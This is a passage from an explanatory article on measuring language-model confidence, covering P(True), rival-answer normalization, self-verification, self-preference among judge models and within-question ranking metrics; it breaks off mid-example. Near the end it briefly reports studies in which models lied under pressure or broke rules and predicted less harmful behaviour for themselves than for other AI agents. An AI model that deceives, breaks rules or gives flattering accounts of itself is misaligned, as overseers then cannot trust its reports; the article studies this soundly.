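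Many of the wrongly answered questions had totals near 0, but others had very high totals, and the mean and median were higher than for correctly answered questions. A substantial share of the correctly answered questions also had totals above 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that some of these were lucky guesses, since a model can answer correctly without being certain.

### Dividing by the scores of rivals

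Their correction assumes that the model's P(True) for an answer is its underlying confidence times a factor *b*, which represents the tendency to affirm and is about the same for all the candidate answers to a question. If the candidates are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, the underlying confidences must add up to 1. The P(True) scores then add up to *b*, so dividing each score by the total recovers the underlying confidence.

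For the two birth years, the total is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20, and each year gets 0.60 / 1.20 = 0.50. If the model also gives 0.60 to each of three other years, the total is 3.00 and each year gets 0.20.

In practice, candidate answers overlap in meaning, so the method uses a separate small model to estimate whether one statement implies or contradicts another. If two rivals mean the same thing, each counts as half, so the same answer isn't counted twice. A rival that is compatible with the original answer counts for little or nothing.

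```
total          = P(True) of the answer
                 + sum over rivals of P(True) × uniqueness × contradiction
adjusted score = P(True) of the answer / max(1, total)
```

The model generates the rival answers itself. Ordinary sampling would mostly repeat the most likely answers, so where possible the software uses beam search, which keeps several of the most probable texts during generation. The full method, called DINCO, then averages the adjusted score with agreement among samples. Wang and Stengel-Eskin combine the two because the answer a model is most likely to write is often not the one it scores highest. In the test with ten candidates, the two matched for Qwen3-8B on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

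The table compares P(True) before and after the adjustment. The first four rows are for trivia questions, and the last two are for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult for leading models.

| Model | Calibration error: original | Calibration error: adjusted | AUROC: original | AUROC: adjusted | AUROC: DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
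| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.720 | 0.806 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.826 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.702 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.644 | 0.729 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.762 |

The adjustment improved both measures for every model. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change AUROC, because the total differs between questions. An answer's score falls more if the model also gave high scores to many rival answers. Mutually exclusive answers to the same question share one total, so dividing by it does not change their order. The adjustment can therefore help a system decide whether to answer, but not which of those answers to choose.

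The adjustment has to account for overlap. Without the weights for uniqueness and contradiction, the adjusted score for Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.358 and an AUROC of 0.778, both worse than those of the original P(True).

Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that the model should not see competing answers while it judges one. If all the candidates are in one prompt, the model can use arithmetic to make its probabilities add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency that the method relies on. Wang and colleagues also found that Llama was more confident when they showed it candidates, which suggests that a list does not remove the tendency to affirm answers.

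Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, tried a simpler adjustment, which they then used to train models to give better verbal confidence. It compares the answer with the other options of a multiple-choice question, or with four generated alternatives if there are none. It has no weights for overlap and does not set a minimum of 1 for the total, but it does include a temperature τ:

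```
adjusted score = P(answer)^(1/τ) / sum of P(candidate)^(1/τ) over all candidates
```

This formula follows the paper's appendix, which applies τ to the logarithm of P(True). The formula in the main text applies τ to P(True) directly. With τ = 0.7 and four alternatives, the main-text formula gives at most 0.51, even if P(True) is 1 for the answer and 0 for every alternative.

The results depended on the temperature. For Llama 3.2-3B, on 2,000 questions from four tests, the original P(True) had a calibration error of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.673. With τ = 0.7 these improved to 0.065 and 0.694, but with τ = 1.5 they were slightly worse than the original, at 0.169 and 0.658. The best temperature ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 across four models, and finding it by comparing calibration errors requires questions with known answers. For a fifth model, Qwen 2.5-3B, no temperature made the adjusted score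 better calibrated than verbal confidence.

Hedna and colleagues also tested DINCO on the four models. Its AUROC was about 0.75 on three of them, higher than their own adjusted score's. It failed on Gemma 2-2B, with a calibration error of 0.408 and an AUROC of 0.566. These AUROCs are only roughly comparable because DINCO selected different answers, which were less accurate on all four models.

### When every candidate is wrong

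The adjustment assumes that the right answer is among the candidates, which is often false on hard questions. In one of the worked examples in the 2022 prompt, the question is 33 × 849 and the brainstormed ideas are 28,347, 1,490, 27,488, 3,409 and 34,561. The product is 28,017, so all five are wrong.

Here are three invented sets of P(True) scores for those five answers, with the resulting score for the first answer, 28,347.

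| P(True) of the five answers | Total | Divided by the total | Divided by the total, or by 1 if the total is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.10, 0.02, 0.05, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.80, 0.02, 0.05, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the model gives every answer a high score, and dividing by the total works well. In the second, it correctly gives all five answers low scores, but plain division raises the score of 28,347 from 0.10 to 0.45. Wang and Stengel-Eskin avoid this by never dividing by less than 1. In the third row, the model gives the wrong answer 28,347 a high score and the others low scores. Neither version helps, because the other answers would also score low if 28,347 were correct.

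The version by Hedna and colleagues has no such minimum, and most of their tests could not reveal the problem because three of the four used multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is always among the candidates. The fourth, on school mathematics, used generated alternatives. Gemma 2-2B got 18.6% of those problems right, and its adjusted score had a calibration error of 0.395, compared with 0.104 on TruthfulQA. Underconfidence can account for at most 0.186 of that error, so more than half of it must come from overconfidence.

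Questions with several correct answers cause the opposite problem. If a model gives both acetaminophen and ibuprofen a P(True) of 0.95 as headache remedies, dividing by the total lowers each to 0.50. The weights in DINCO prevent this only if the small model classifies the two answers as compatible.

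## Judging one's own answers and judging another model's

So far, the model judging an answer has usually been the model that wrote it. But the true/false prompt can include any model's answer, and it usually doesn't identify its author. A developer who wants a second opinion therefore has to decide whether to ask the same model again or a different one.

Three easily confused claims bear on that decision, and testing each requires a different comparison. The first is that a model's own answers are harder for it to judge, so its scores separate right from wrong less well. The second is that a model gives its own answers higher scores than equally good answers from elsewhere. The third is that a model has special knowledge of itself, which would let it judge its own answers better than an equally capable outsider could.

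| Claim | Comparison | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers are harder to judge | One judge, several authors | Some authors' answers are harder for every judge |
| A model favors its own answers | One judge, its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers to the same questions | The judge accepts almost anything on questions it cannot solve |
| A model has special knowledge of itself | One author, several judges | The author is the better judge of everyone's answers |

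The alternative explanations are easy to overlook. Suppose models A and B judge their own and each other's answers, with these invented AUROCs.

| | A judges | B judges |
|---|---|---|
| A's answers | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| B's answers | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Model A scores 0.70 when judging its own answers and 0.80 when judging B's, while model B scores 0.65 on A's answers and 0.75 on its own. A scores lower on its own answers than on B's because A's answers are harder for both judges. It scores higher than B on A's answers because it is the better judge of both sets, not because it has special knowledge of itself. Being the author makes no difference here, since the average score is 0.725 both when the models judge their own answers and when they judge each other's.

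A model can favor its own answers without changing its AUROC on them. If it adds 0.1 to the score of every answer it wrote, right or wrong, AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. The extra 0.1 matters when software compares those scores with the scores of another model's answers or accepts every answer above a fixed cut-off.

### Whose answers are hard to judge

Kadavath and colleagues had base models of four sizes judge one another's samples. Samples from smaller models were easier to judge, whatever the judge's size. Larger models were better judges, even of their own samples.

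The largest model's own samples were therefore the hardest of the four sets for it to judge, while the smallest model's own samples were the easiest for it. The experiment is good evidence that stronger models write answers that are harder to judge, but it does not isolate the effect of a model judging its own answers.

Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's samples may lie near its own decision boundary, the line between answers it would accept and those it would reject. Sampling has already filtered out most of the answers to which the model assigns low probability. A model that has learned a little about *Frankenstein* will hardly ever name Leo Tolstoy as the author, and its mistakes will be more like "Percy Shelley". A weaker model may write "Leo Tolstoy", which a slightly stronger judge can easily reject.

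This filtering can have a large effect on AUROC. Suppose a well-calibrated judge narrows every question down to two answers and gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it samples its own answers with those probabilities, 60 of 100 samples will score 0.6, of which 36 are correct, and 40 will score 0.4, of which 16 are correct. The AUROC is 0.60. Now suppose a weaker model writes the answers. Half of its samples are obvious mistakes that the judge scores near zero, and the other half are like the judge's own. The AUROC rises to 0.87, although the judge is no better at choosing between the two plausible answers.

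Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) provide a more balanced comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using pairs of post-trained models of similar size. They trained each model to judge whether answers to MMLU's academic questions were correct, and used its probability of "yes" as the score. In the table, models of about 70 billion parameters judge the first two sets of answers, and models of 7 or 8 billion judge the last two.

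| Answers written by | AUROC of the Qwen judge | AUROC of the Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.875 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.791 | 0.790 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.775 |

For the larger pair, the AUROC averages 0.813 when models judge their own answers and 0.830 when they judge each other's. For the smaller pair, the averages are 0.783 and 0.797. A model's own answers may be slightly harder for it to judge, but each test had only about 3,500 questions, so differences this small could be chance. Without any extra training, the smaller pair did better on their own answers, averaging 0.617 compared with 0.588 on each other's.

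### Accepting one's own mistakes

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, studied self-verification on questions about medical images, using five datasets and six models that take images and text. Each model answered a question and then judged its own answer in a fresh prompt that included the image. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the model was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one.

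A lenient judge would accept most wrong answers from any author, so the 71.0% alone does not show favoritism. Jin and colleagues therefore had every model judge wrong answers from all six models, without revealing who wrote them. They adjusted statistically for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each author's mistakes were. After adjustment, all six models were still more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

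The odds are the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two conditions. If a judge accepts 50% of other models' mistakes, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 70% of its own. With an odds ratio of 8.53, it would accept about 90%.

These large effects could arise without favoritism. A model's own mistakes are all on questions that it got wrong, whereas other models' mistakes include some on questions that it can answer. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of wrong answers to questions it cannot solve and 30% of wrong answers to questions it can, regardless of which model wrote them. It will accept 80% of its own mistakes. If another model's mistakes are split evenly between the two kinds of question, it will accept 55% of those, which gives an odds ratio of 3.3.

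Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this when they repeated four earlier studies of self-preference with 16 models and nine datasets. Each judge model chose between two answers to the same question. The researchers took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one and recorded the probability that the judge voted for it. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival answer, and recorded the probability again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

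On average, the judge's probability of voting for another model's worse answer accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. In 44% of the experiments, the judge either showed no bias toward its own answers or was biased against them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions.

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
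|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge chooses almost at random, so it picks its own worse answer about half the time and would do the same with another model's. The largest judge picks its own worse answer less than half as often as the smallest does, but still about twice as often as it picks another model's worse answer. Some of this may be real disagreement about quality, because a panel of three other models decided which answer was worse.

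On QuALITY, a reading test with definite correct answers, two of three judges were less likely to choose their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. The third, Llama 4 Scout, favored its own by 6.5 points.

### How much verification improves the answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a system gains by keeping only the answers that a verifier accepts. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, mathematics, science and general knowledge. The verifiers reasoned in writing and then labeled each answer "correct" or "incorrect". The main measure is verifier gain, where the solver is the model that wrote the answers:

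```
precision     = correct answers accepted / all answers accepted
verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy
```

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 50 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. The verifier's precision is 50/75, or 67%, a gain of about 7 points over the solver's 60% accuracy. A verifier that accepts every answer has a precision of 60% and a gain of zero, even though 60% of its verdicts are right.

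Verifier gain is meant to predict the improvement from sampling answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested this on 144 solver-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per question, and found that pairs with a higher verifier gain tended to improve more.

The measure pools questions, however, so it can be misleading for a particular pair. Suppose a solver is right 90% of the time on one question and 10% of the time on another, and the verifier accepts every answer to the first and a random tenth of the answers to the second. Precision is 83% and solver accuracy is 50%, for a gain of 33 points. But sampling until the verifier accepts an answer does not improve accuracy on either question, because the verifier does not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

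Gains were smallest when models verified their own answers. They were somewhat larger when the verifier was a different model from the same family, such as another size of Qwen3, and largest when it came from a different family. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They tended to accept a larger share of the wrong answers from their own family, including their own, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

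Part of the contrast for strong models comes from the solvers they are paired with. For example, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones gains 8 points with a solver that is 90% accurate, but 35 points with one that is 40% accurate, because there are more mistakes to remove. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is also strong, but its average across families includes much weaker solvers. The rates at which verifiers accept wrong answers are better evidence because they do not depend directly on how many answers are wrong, though weaker models' mistakes may still be easier to spot.

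Lu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues used yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities, so their results depend on how readily each verifier accepts an answer. A model that accepts most of its own mistakes may still have a P(True) that ranks its answers well. For example, if a model gives its correct answers a P(True) of 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.7, it accepts every mistake at a cut-off of 0.5 but none at 0.8.

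### Why a model might miss its own mistakes

A model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. Jin and colleagues had models answer the medical questions a second time without showing them their earlier wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original mistake or was compatible with it. A model that checks an answer by solving the problem again will therefore often confirm its own error.

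*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested judge models that first write their own answer and then use it as a reference. This made a judge much better at catching wrong answers when its own answer was right, but made its judgments worse when its own answer was wrong. A model evaluating its own wrong answer will often have a wrong reference too, which makes its judgment less reliable.

Repeated mistakes would also explain why Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. A model can check a completed Sudoku against the rules without solving the puzzle again, but it has to check a remembered fact using the same memory that produced it.

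If repeated mistakes are the problem, a check that brings in new evidence should help more. Jin and colleagues tested this on answers the verifier had accepted. When a second attempt gave a different answer, the model wrote a narrow question about the visual detail that separated the two answers. It then answered that question from the image without seeing either answer. This check overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones.

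Repeating the ordinary check was much less useful. When Jin and colleagues fed the verdicts back to the model over five turns, it corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of its initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the verifier accepted them.

Using another model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. A judge from a different developer may therefore be less independent than it seems.

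A model might also accept an answer because the reasoning or wording is familiar. Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were by turning each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and verifier gain across model families fell as similarity rose.

This measure does not separate style from content. Two models that make the same mistake will also write similar solutions, so shared mistakes could produce the same correlation. The medical results suggest that style can't be the whole explanation, because many of those questions ask for a finding, a count or a side of the body, which leaves little room for a recognizable style. A direct test would reword each answer without changing its content.

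Reasoning models may gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from self-verification, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained somewhat more.

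Lu and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised average solver accuracy by 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 points for Qwen3. In both families, it also made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced their gains from self-verification. The gains from using these models to verify other families' answers increased, especially for Qwen3.

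These results fit the idea that a model corrects the mistakes it can recognize while solving a problem, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones it can't recognize. But reasoning models are also more accurate, which leaves less room for improvement, and the word "wait" does not prove that a model checked anything. A stronger test would be to stop a model from checking its work as it solves a problem, and then measure whether a separate check becomes more useful.

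### Whether a model has special knowledge of itself

When a model evaluates its own answer in a fresh prompt, it receives only the text, as any other model would. It no longer has access to the internal activity that produced the answer, and Kadavath and colleagues note that models typically have no explicit way to distinguish their own tokens from someone else's. Any special knowledge the model has about its own answers would therefore have to come from the parameters it used to generate them.

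Kadavath and colleagues looked for such knowledge with P(IK), a model's trained estimate of whether it will answer a question correctly. A high P(IK) could mean that that particular model can answer the question or just that the question is easy for everyone. To tell these apart, they used two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture but different training text. One was trained on a high-quality dataset four times, and the other was trained on it once, along with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

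The researchers trained two models, A and B, each to estimate its own P(IK) on trivia. They then looked at the test questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B.

| Model that answered correctly | Average estimate from A | Average estimate from B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B alone | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave P(IK) estimates about 6 points higher to the questions that it could answer. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have given higher estimates to the same questions. This is evidence that P(IK) also depends on what each model knows, though the difference is small.

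The researchers then swapped the training data, so that each model also learned to predict the other's success. The AUROC for predicting A's success was 0.863 whichever model they started from. For predicting B's success, it was 0.872 when they started from B and 0.846 when they started from A. On average, models reached 0.868 when predicting their own success and 0.855 when predicting the other's.

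Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Masked by Consensus* why such an advantage is hard to detect. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's internal activity as it read the question, and others used a different model's activity on the same question. The study compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems.

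On the full test sets, probes generally predicted whether a model's answers were correct no better from its own activity than from another model's. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that predicts whether Llama will answer correctly will usually be right about Qwen too. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, using a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. They suggest that the factual advantage comes from each model's own memory, since the advantage grew in the later stages of processing.

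Unlike P(True), these probes use internal activity directly. Xiao and colleagues tested something closer to P(True) by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to predict, without seeing the answer, whether each of the two models would answer a question correctly. Qwen predicted Llama's success slightly better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.753 against 0.747. Qwen also predicted its own success better than Llama could, at 0.763 against 0.732. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness, and that using a stronger judge matters more.

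On average, self-prediction still has a small advantage in these results, 0.755 against 0.743, about the same as in the P(IK) swap. When the judges could see the answers, the difference reversed. Perhaps a model is slightly better at predicting which questions it can answer, but loses that advantage when judging an answer it was already likely to give. The differences are too small to tell.

Training on a record of past answers helped a model judge correctness much more than having written the answer did. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the successes and failures of eight models, and it then predicted whether Llama-3-70B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). This is not a fair test of self-knowledge, because Llama had no such training. But the Qwen3-8B trained on eight models also judged Qwen3-8B's answers better than a version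 trained only on its own record (0.867 against 0.835), though it had seen about eight times as many examples.

Studies of how well models predict their own behavior more generally have found a similar pattern. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models questions such as whether editing the prompt would change their answer. In one example, adding a misleading fact to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both models predicted that it would not. Training improved such predictions, but models usually weren't consistently better than other models at predicting themselves. For example, a Qwen model could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could. The exception was one task on which Qwen3-8B was paired with GPT-OSS-20B, where self-prediction did have an advantage.

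Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's self-predictions are specific to it or would fit any AI assistant. They ran nine evaluations covering behavior such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules. Even after seeing the exact test questions, models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their actual behavior. When models were asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. For the average of other models' predictions about themselves, it was 0.35. Larger, more recent models did not show clearly better self-knowledge.

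Models predicted less harmful behavior and higher accuracy on academic questions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

The academic questions are the part of this study closest to P(True), because they required models to predict how their accuracy would vary by subject. Models largely find the same subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. A model's predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.43 with its actual accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the average accuracy of the other models, which can be calculated without asking the model anything.

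## Ranking answers to the same question

A system that samples several answers to a question and keeps one needs a score that ranks those answers. Pooled AUROC is a poor measure of how well a score does this, because nearly all the pairs it compares are answers to different questions. A score can have an excellent pooled AUROC and perfect calibration yet not help choose among answers to the same question.

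### How a good pooled AUROC can mislead

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which a model answers the easy half of a test correctly 95% of the time and the hard half 5% of the time. Every answer to an easy question gets a score of 0.95, and every answer to a hard question gets 0.05.

These scores are perfectly calibrated, since 95% of the answers with a score of 0.95 are correct, as are 5% of those with a score of 0.05. We can compute the pooled AUROC from 100 answers to easy questions and 100 to hard ones. Of these, 100 are correct and 100 are incorrect, which makes 10,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

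| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To an easy question | To a hard question | 95 × 95 = 9,025 | Correct answer |
| To an easy question | To an easy question | 95 × 5 = 475 | Tie |
| To a hard question | To a hard question | 5 × 95 = 475 | Tie |
| To a hard question | To an easy question | 5 × 5 = 25 | Incorrect answer |

With ties counting half, the pooled AUROC is (9,025 + 475) / 10,000 = 0.95. The Brier score is 0.0475, much better than the 0.25 of a constant prediction. The self-evaluation scores work very well for abstention, since a developer who publishes only the answers with a score of 0.95 will have an error rate of 5%. But all the answers to any one question have the same score, so the AUROC within each question is 0.5, and choosing the highest-scoring answer means choosing at random.

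Better ranking within questions would hardly change the pooled figure. Suppose the test has 100 questions with 20 samples each, giving a million pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Only 1,900 of those pairs are answers to the same question. If the correct answer were ranked above the incorrect one in all 1,900, and the other pairs stayed the same, pooled AUROC would rise from 0.950 to 0.951.

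Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found a similar pattern in real data. They tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They computed scores from the response's own token probabilities, not from P(True). One score, the logit gap, is the difference between the logits of the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens, averaged over the response. The correct response had the larger gap in 80.1% of pairs from different questions but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question, with ties counting half. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the 80.1% for different questions, because those pairs made up 99% of the total.

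Part of that difference comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which have no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare. Zhou and colleagues checked this with a related measure, the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher success rate also has the higher average score. This was 0.740 across all questions and 0.666 across questions with both correct and incorrect responses. The AUROC for ranking responses to the same question was 0.615, and the difference between 0.666 and 0.615 could be due to chance.

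The opening tokens of a response were enough to rank questions by difficulty, but they gave almost no information about which of several responses was correct. The final tokens gave more. P(True) should have an advantage here because it is computed after the answer is complete.

Pooled AUROC can also understate how well a model ranks answers to the same question. Suppose a model always scores correct answers slightly higher than incorrect answers to the same question, but its overall score level varies between questions for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Choosing the highest-scoring answer would then work perfectly, while pooled AUROC could be close to 0.5. The tendency to affirm claims about unfamiliar subjects, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin tried to correct, could have this effect.

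### Counting pairs within a question

Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore define within-question discrimination separately. For each question, they pair every correct sample with every incorrect one and count the pairs in which the correct sample has the higher score:

```
pairs(q) = correct samples for q × incorrect samples for q
wins(q)  = pairs in which the correct sample scores higher

within-question discrimination =
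    sum of wins(q) over all questions / sum of pairs(q) over all questions
```

A question contributes nothing if its samples are all correct or all incorrect. Otherwise, the formula gives the most weight to questions that the model gets right about half the time. With 30 samples, a question with 15 correct answers has 15 × 15 = 225 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, one with 27 has 27 × 3 = 81, and one with 29 has 29 × 1 = 29.

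The alternative is to calculate the share of wins for each question and average the shares, so that every question counts equally. Suppose a score wins 135 of 225 pairs on one question and 26 of 29 on another. Pooling the pairs gives 161/254, or 63%, while averaging the two shares gives 75%. The average gives the second question the same weight as the first, although the second result depends on a single incorrect sample.

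Whether a score appears to work can depend on whether every question or every pair of answers counts equally. For Gemma 4 26B, one of the models in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the logit gap had a within-question AUROC of 0.568 when questions counted equally, but 0.498, no better than chance, when pairs did.

Neither method weights questions by how much choosing the highest-scored answer could improve accuracy. A question with 1 correct sample out of 30 and a question with 29 correct samples out of 30 both have 29 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Random choice is right 3% of the time on the first question and 97% on the second. A score that ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one would raise both to 100%, a gain of 97 points on the first question and 3 on the second.

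Discrimination also depends on how ties are counted. The formula above counts a tie as a failure, because it requires the correct sample to score strictly higher, whereas AUROC gives a tie half credit. This matters little for a probability with many decimal places, but a lot for a score with only a few possible values. Suppose a model rates each answer 1 or 0, and gives a 1 to 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its incorrect ones. The correct answer scores higher in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of pairs and lower in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%, and the other 66% are ties. Discrimination is 27% if ties count as failures and 60% if they get half credit. Half credit is more realistic for selection, since a random choice between two tied answers will be right half the time.

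### Comparing four confidence scores

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. The models answered about 17,000 questions from four datasets: school mathematics, competition mathematics, academic questions and reasoning puzzles. Each model wrote 30 responses to every question, reasoning step by step before giving its answer.

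To get P(True), the researchers appended a sentence to each response in which the model rates its confidence as 0 or 1, then read the probability of "1". They used digits because "True" and "False" were the answers to some questions, which seemed to confuse the models. The original method uses a fresh prompt, but here the rating continues the response, so the model judges the reasoning along with the answer.

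The table gives averages over all models and datasets. The researchers applied temperature scaling before calculating the calibration errors and Brier scores.

| Score | Within-question discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 |
| Sequence probability, normalized by length | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| Verbal confidence, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
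| Verbal confidence, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 |

P(True) ranked answers to the same question best. The binary verbal score had by far the lowest calibration error but the worst discrimination, and the 0-to-100 score had the best Brier score but came third on discrimination. A developer who chose a method by calibration error or Brier score, the usual measures, would have chosen one of the two worst at ranking samples.

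P(True) and the binary verbal score come from the same prompt. The only difference is that P(True) uses the probability of the digit "1", while the verbal score uses whichever digit the model writes. A written "1" does not show whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.80.

The binary score's low calibration error is probably due to how little the score varies. If a model writes "1" after almost every answer, temperature scaling can bring the score close to the model's average accuracy.

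However, the strict formula is unlikely to have produced the 52.2%. Under that formula, a score with two values ranks a pair correctly only if the correct answer gets a 1 and the incorrect one gets a 0. To do that in 52.2% of pairs, a model would have to accept about 72% of its correct answers and reject about 72% of its incorrect ones, which would separate them much better than the other scores did. The published figures probably give ties half credit, which would fit the paper's description of 50% as chance. In that case, 52.2% could mean that a model accepts about 95% of its correct answers and 91% of its incorrect ones.

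Given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, P(True) is higher for the correct one about 62 times in 100. This is the best overall result, but it is only modestly better than the 50 expected by chance. The rate was above 50% for all 36 combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 53.5% to 81.4%. For Gemma 2 9B on competition mathematics, the correct answer had the higher P(True) more often when the two scores were further apart.

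Taubenfeld and colleagues also examined how low-scoring answers differ from high-scoring ones. Two doctoral students read 90 responses to academic questions, without seeing the scores or the correct answers, and noted any faults in the reasoning that made them doubt the result. They found faults in 67% of the responses that the model had scored lowest among three samples for a question, and in 33% of those it had scored highest. Low-scoring responses more often reached a result that was not among the options (38% against 13%) or left out necessary calculations (22% against 2%). The rates of wavering between several options did not clearly differ (11% against 16%).

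These responses all came from questions where either majority voting or confidence-weighted voting was right, but not both, so the percentages may not be typical. Still, they suggest that P(True) partly reflects visible flaws in the written reasoning, and a one-word answer to a factual question has no reasoning to inspect.

### Ranking short factual answers

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested scores on answers to the same question to find out whether language models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs reveal. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs that the model ranks correctly, so this measure depends on the score used for the ranking.

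The study used about 1,700 questions on four subjects: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question, the researchers took the model's most likely answer, generated one token at a time, and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. A larger model from another family compared each answer with the reference answer. The measure counts each distinct answer once, however often the model produced it. It gives every question equal weight and treats a tie as a failure.

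On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. The researchers therefore added the reference answer to the list whenever the model had not produced it, which happened on 64% of questions. So the results partly reflect how a model judges correct answers that it would almost never give.

The researchers compared P(True) with sequence probability, raw and normalized for length. P(True) ranked the answers best for every model and subject. They left out verbal confidence because it had done so poorly in early trials.

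A classifier trained on the model's internal activations did better still in all twelve comparisons, ranking on average 40% more pairs correctly than the best score from output probabilities. The 40% is a relative improvement, such as from 50% of pairs to 70%. The average improvement was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every incorrect answer even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

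One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores for Gemma's answers.

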